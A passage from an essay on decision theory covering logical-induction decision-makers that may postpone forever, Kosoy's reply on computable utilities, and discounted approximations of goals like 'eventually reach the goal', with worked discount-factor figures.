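This works well for the button because waiting has no benefit. Demski concedes that when waiting has a benefit, a decision-maker based on logical induction could postpone forever while still believing that it would eventually stop. No finite number of days would prove that belief wrong.

In her review of Demski's post, Kosoy replies that researchers should first understand the simpler theory of computable utilities, which is far from complete. The updating can also be impossible, as in her example of the random computer program.

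Another response is to replace a discontinuous preference with a continuous one that is close to it. Yang and colleagues examine several discounted versions of goals like "eventually reach the goal". Each version is continuous but matches the original goal only in a limit that the discount factors never reach. For example, we could value finding the manuscript after t years at γᵗ. With γ = 0.99, finding it after a century is worth 0.37, which is a poor match for someone who doesn't care when it is found. With γ = 0.9999, it is worth 0.99, but to keep the error below 0.05 we have to look about 30,000 years ahead instead of 300.
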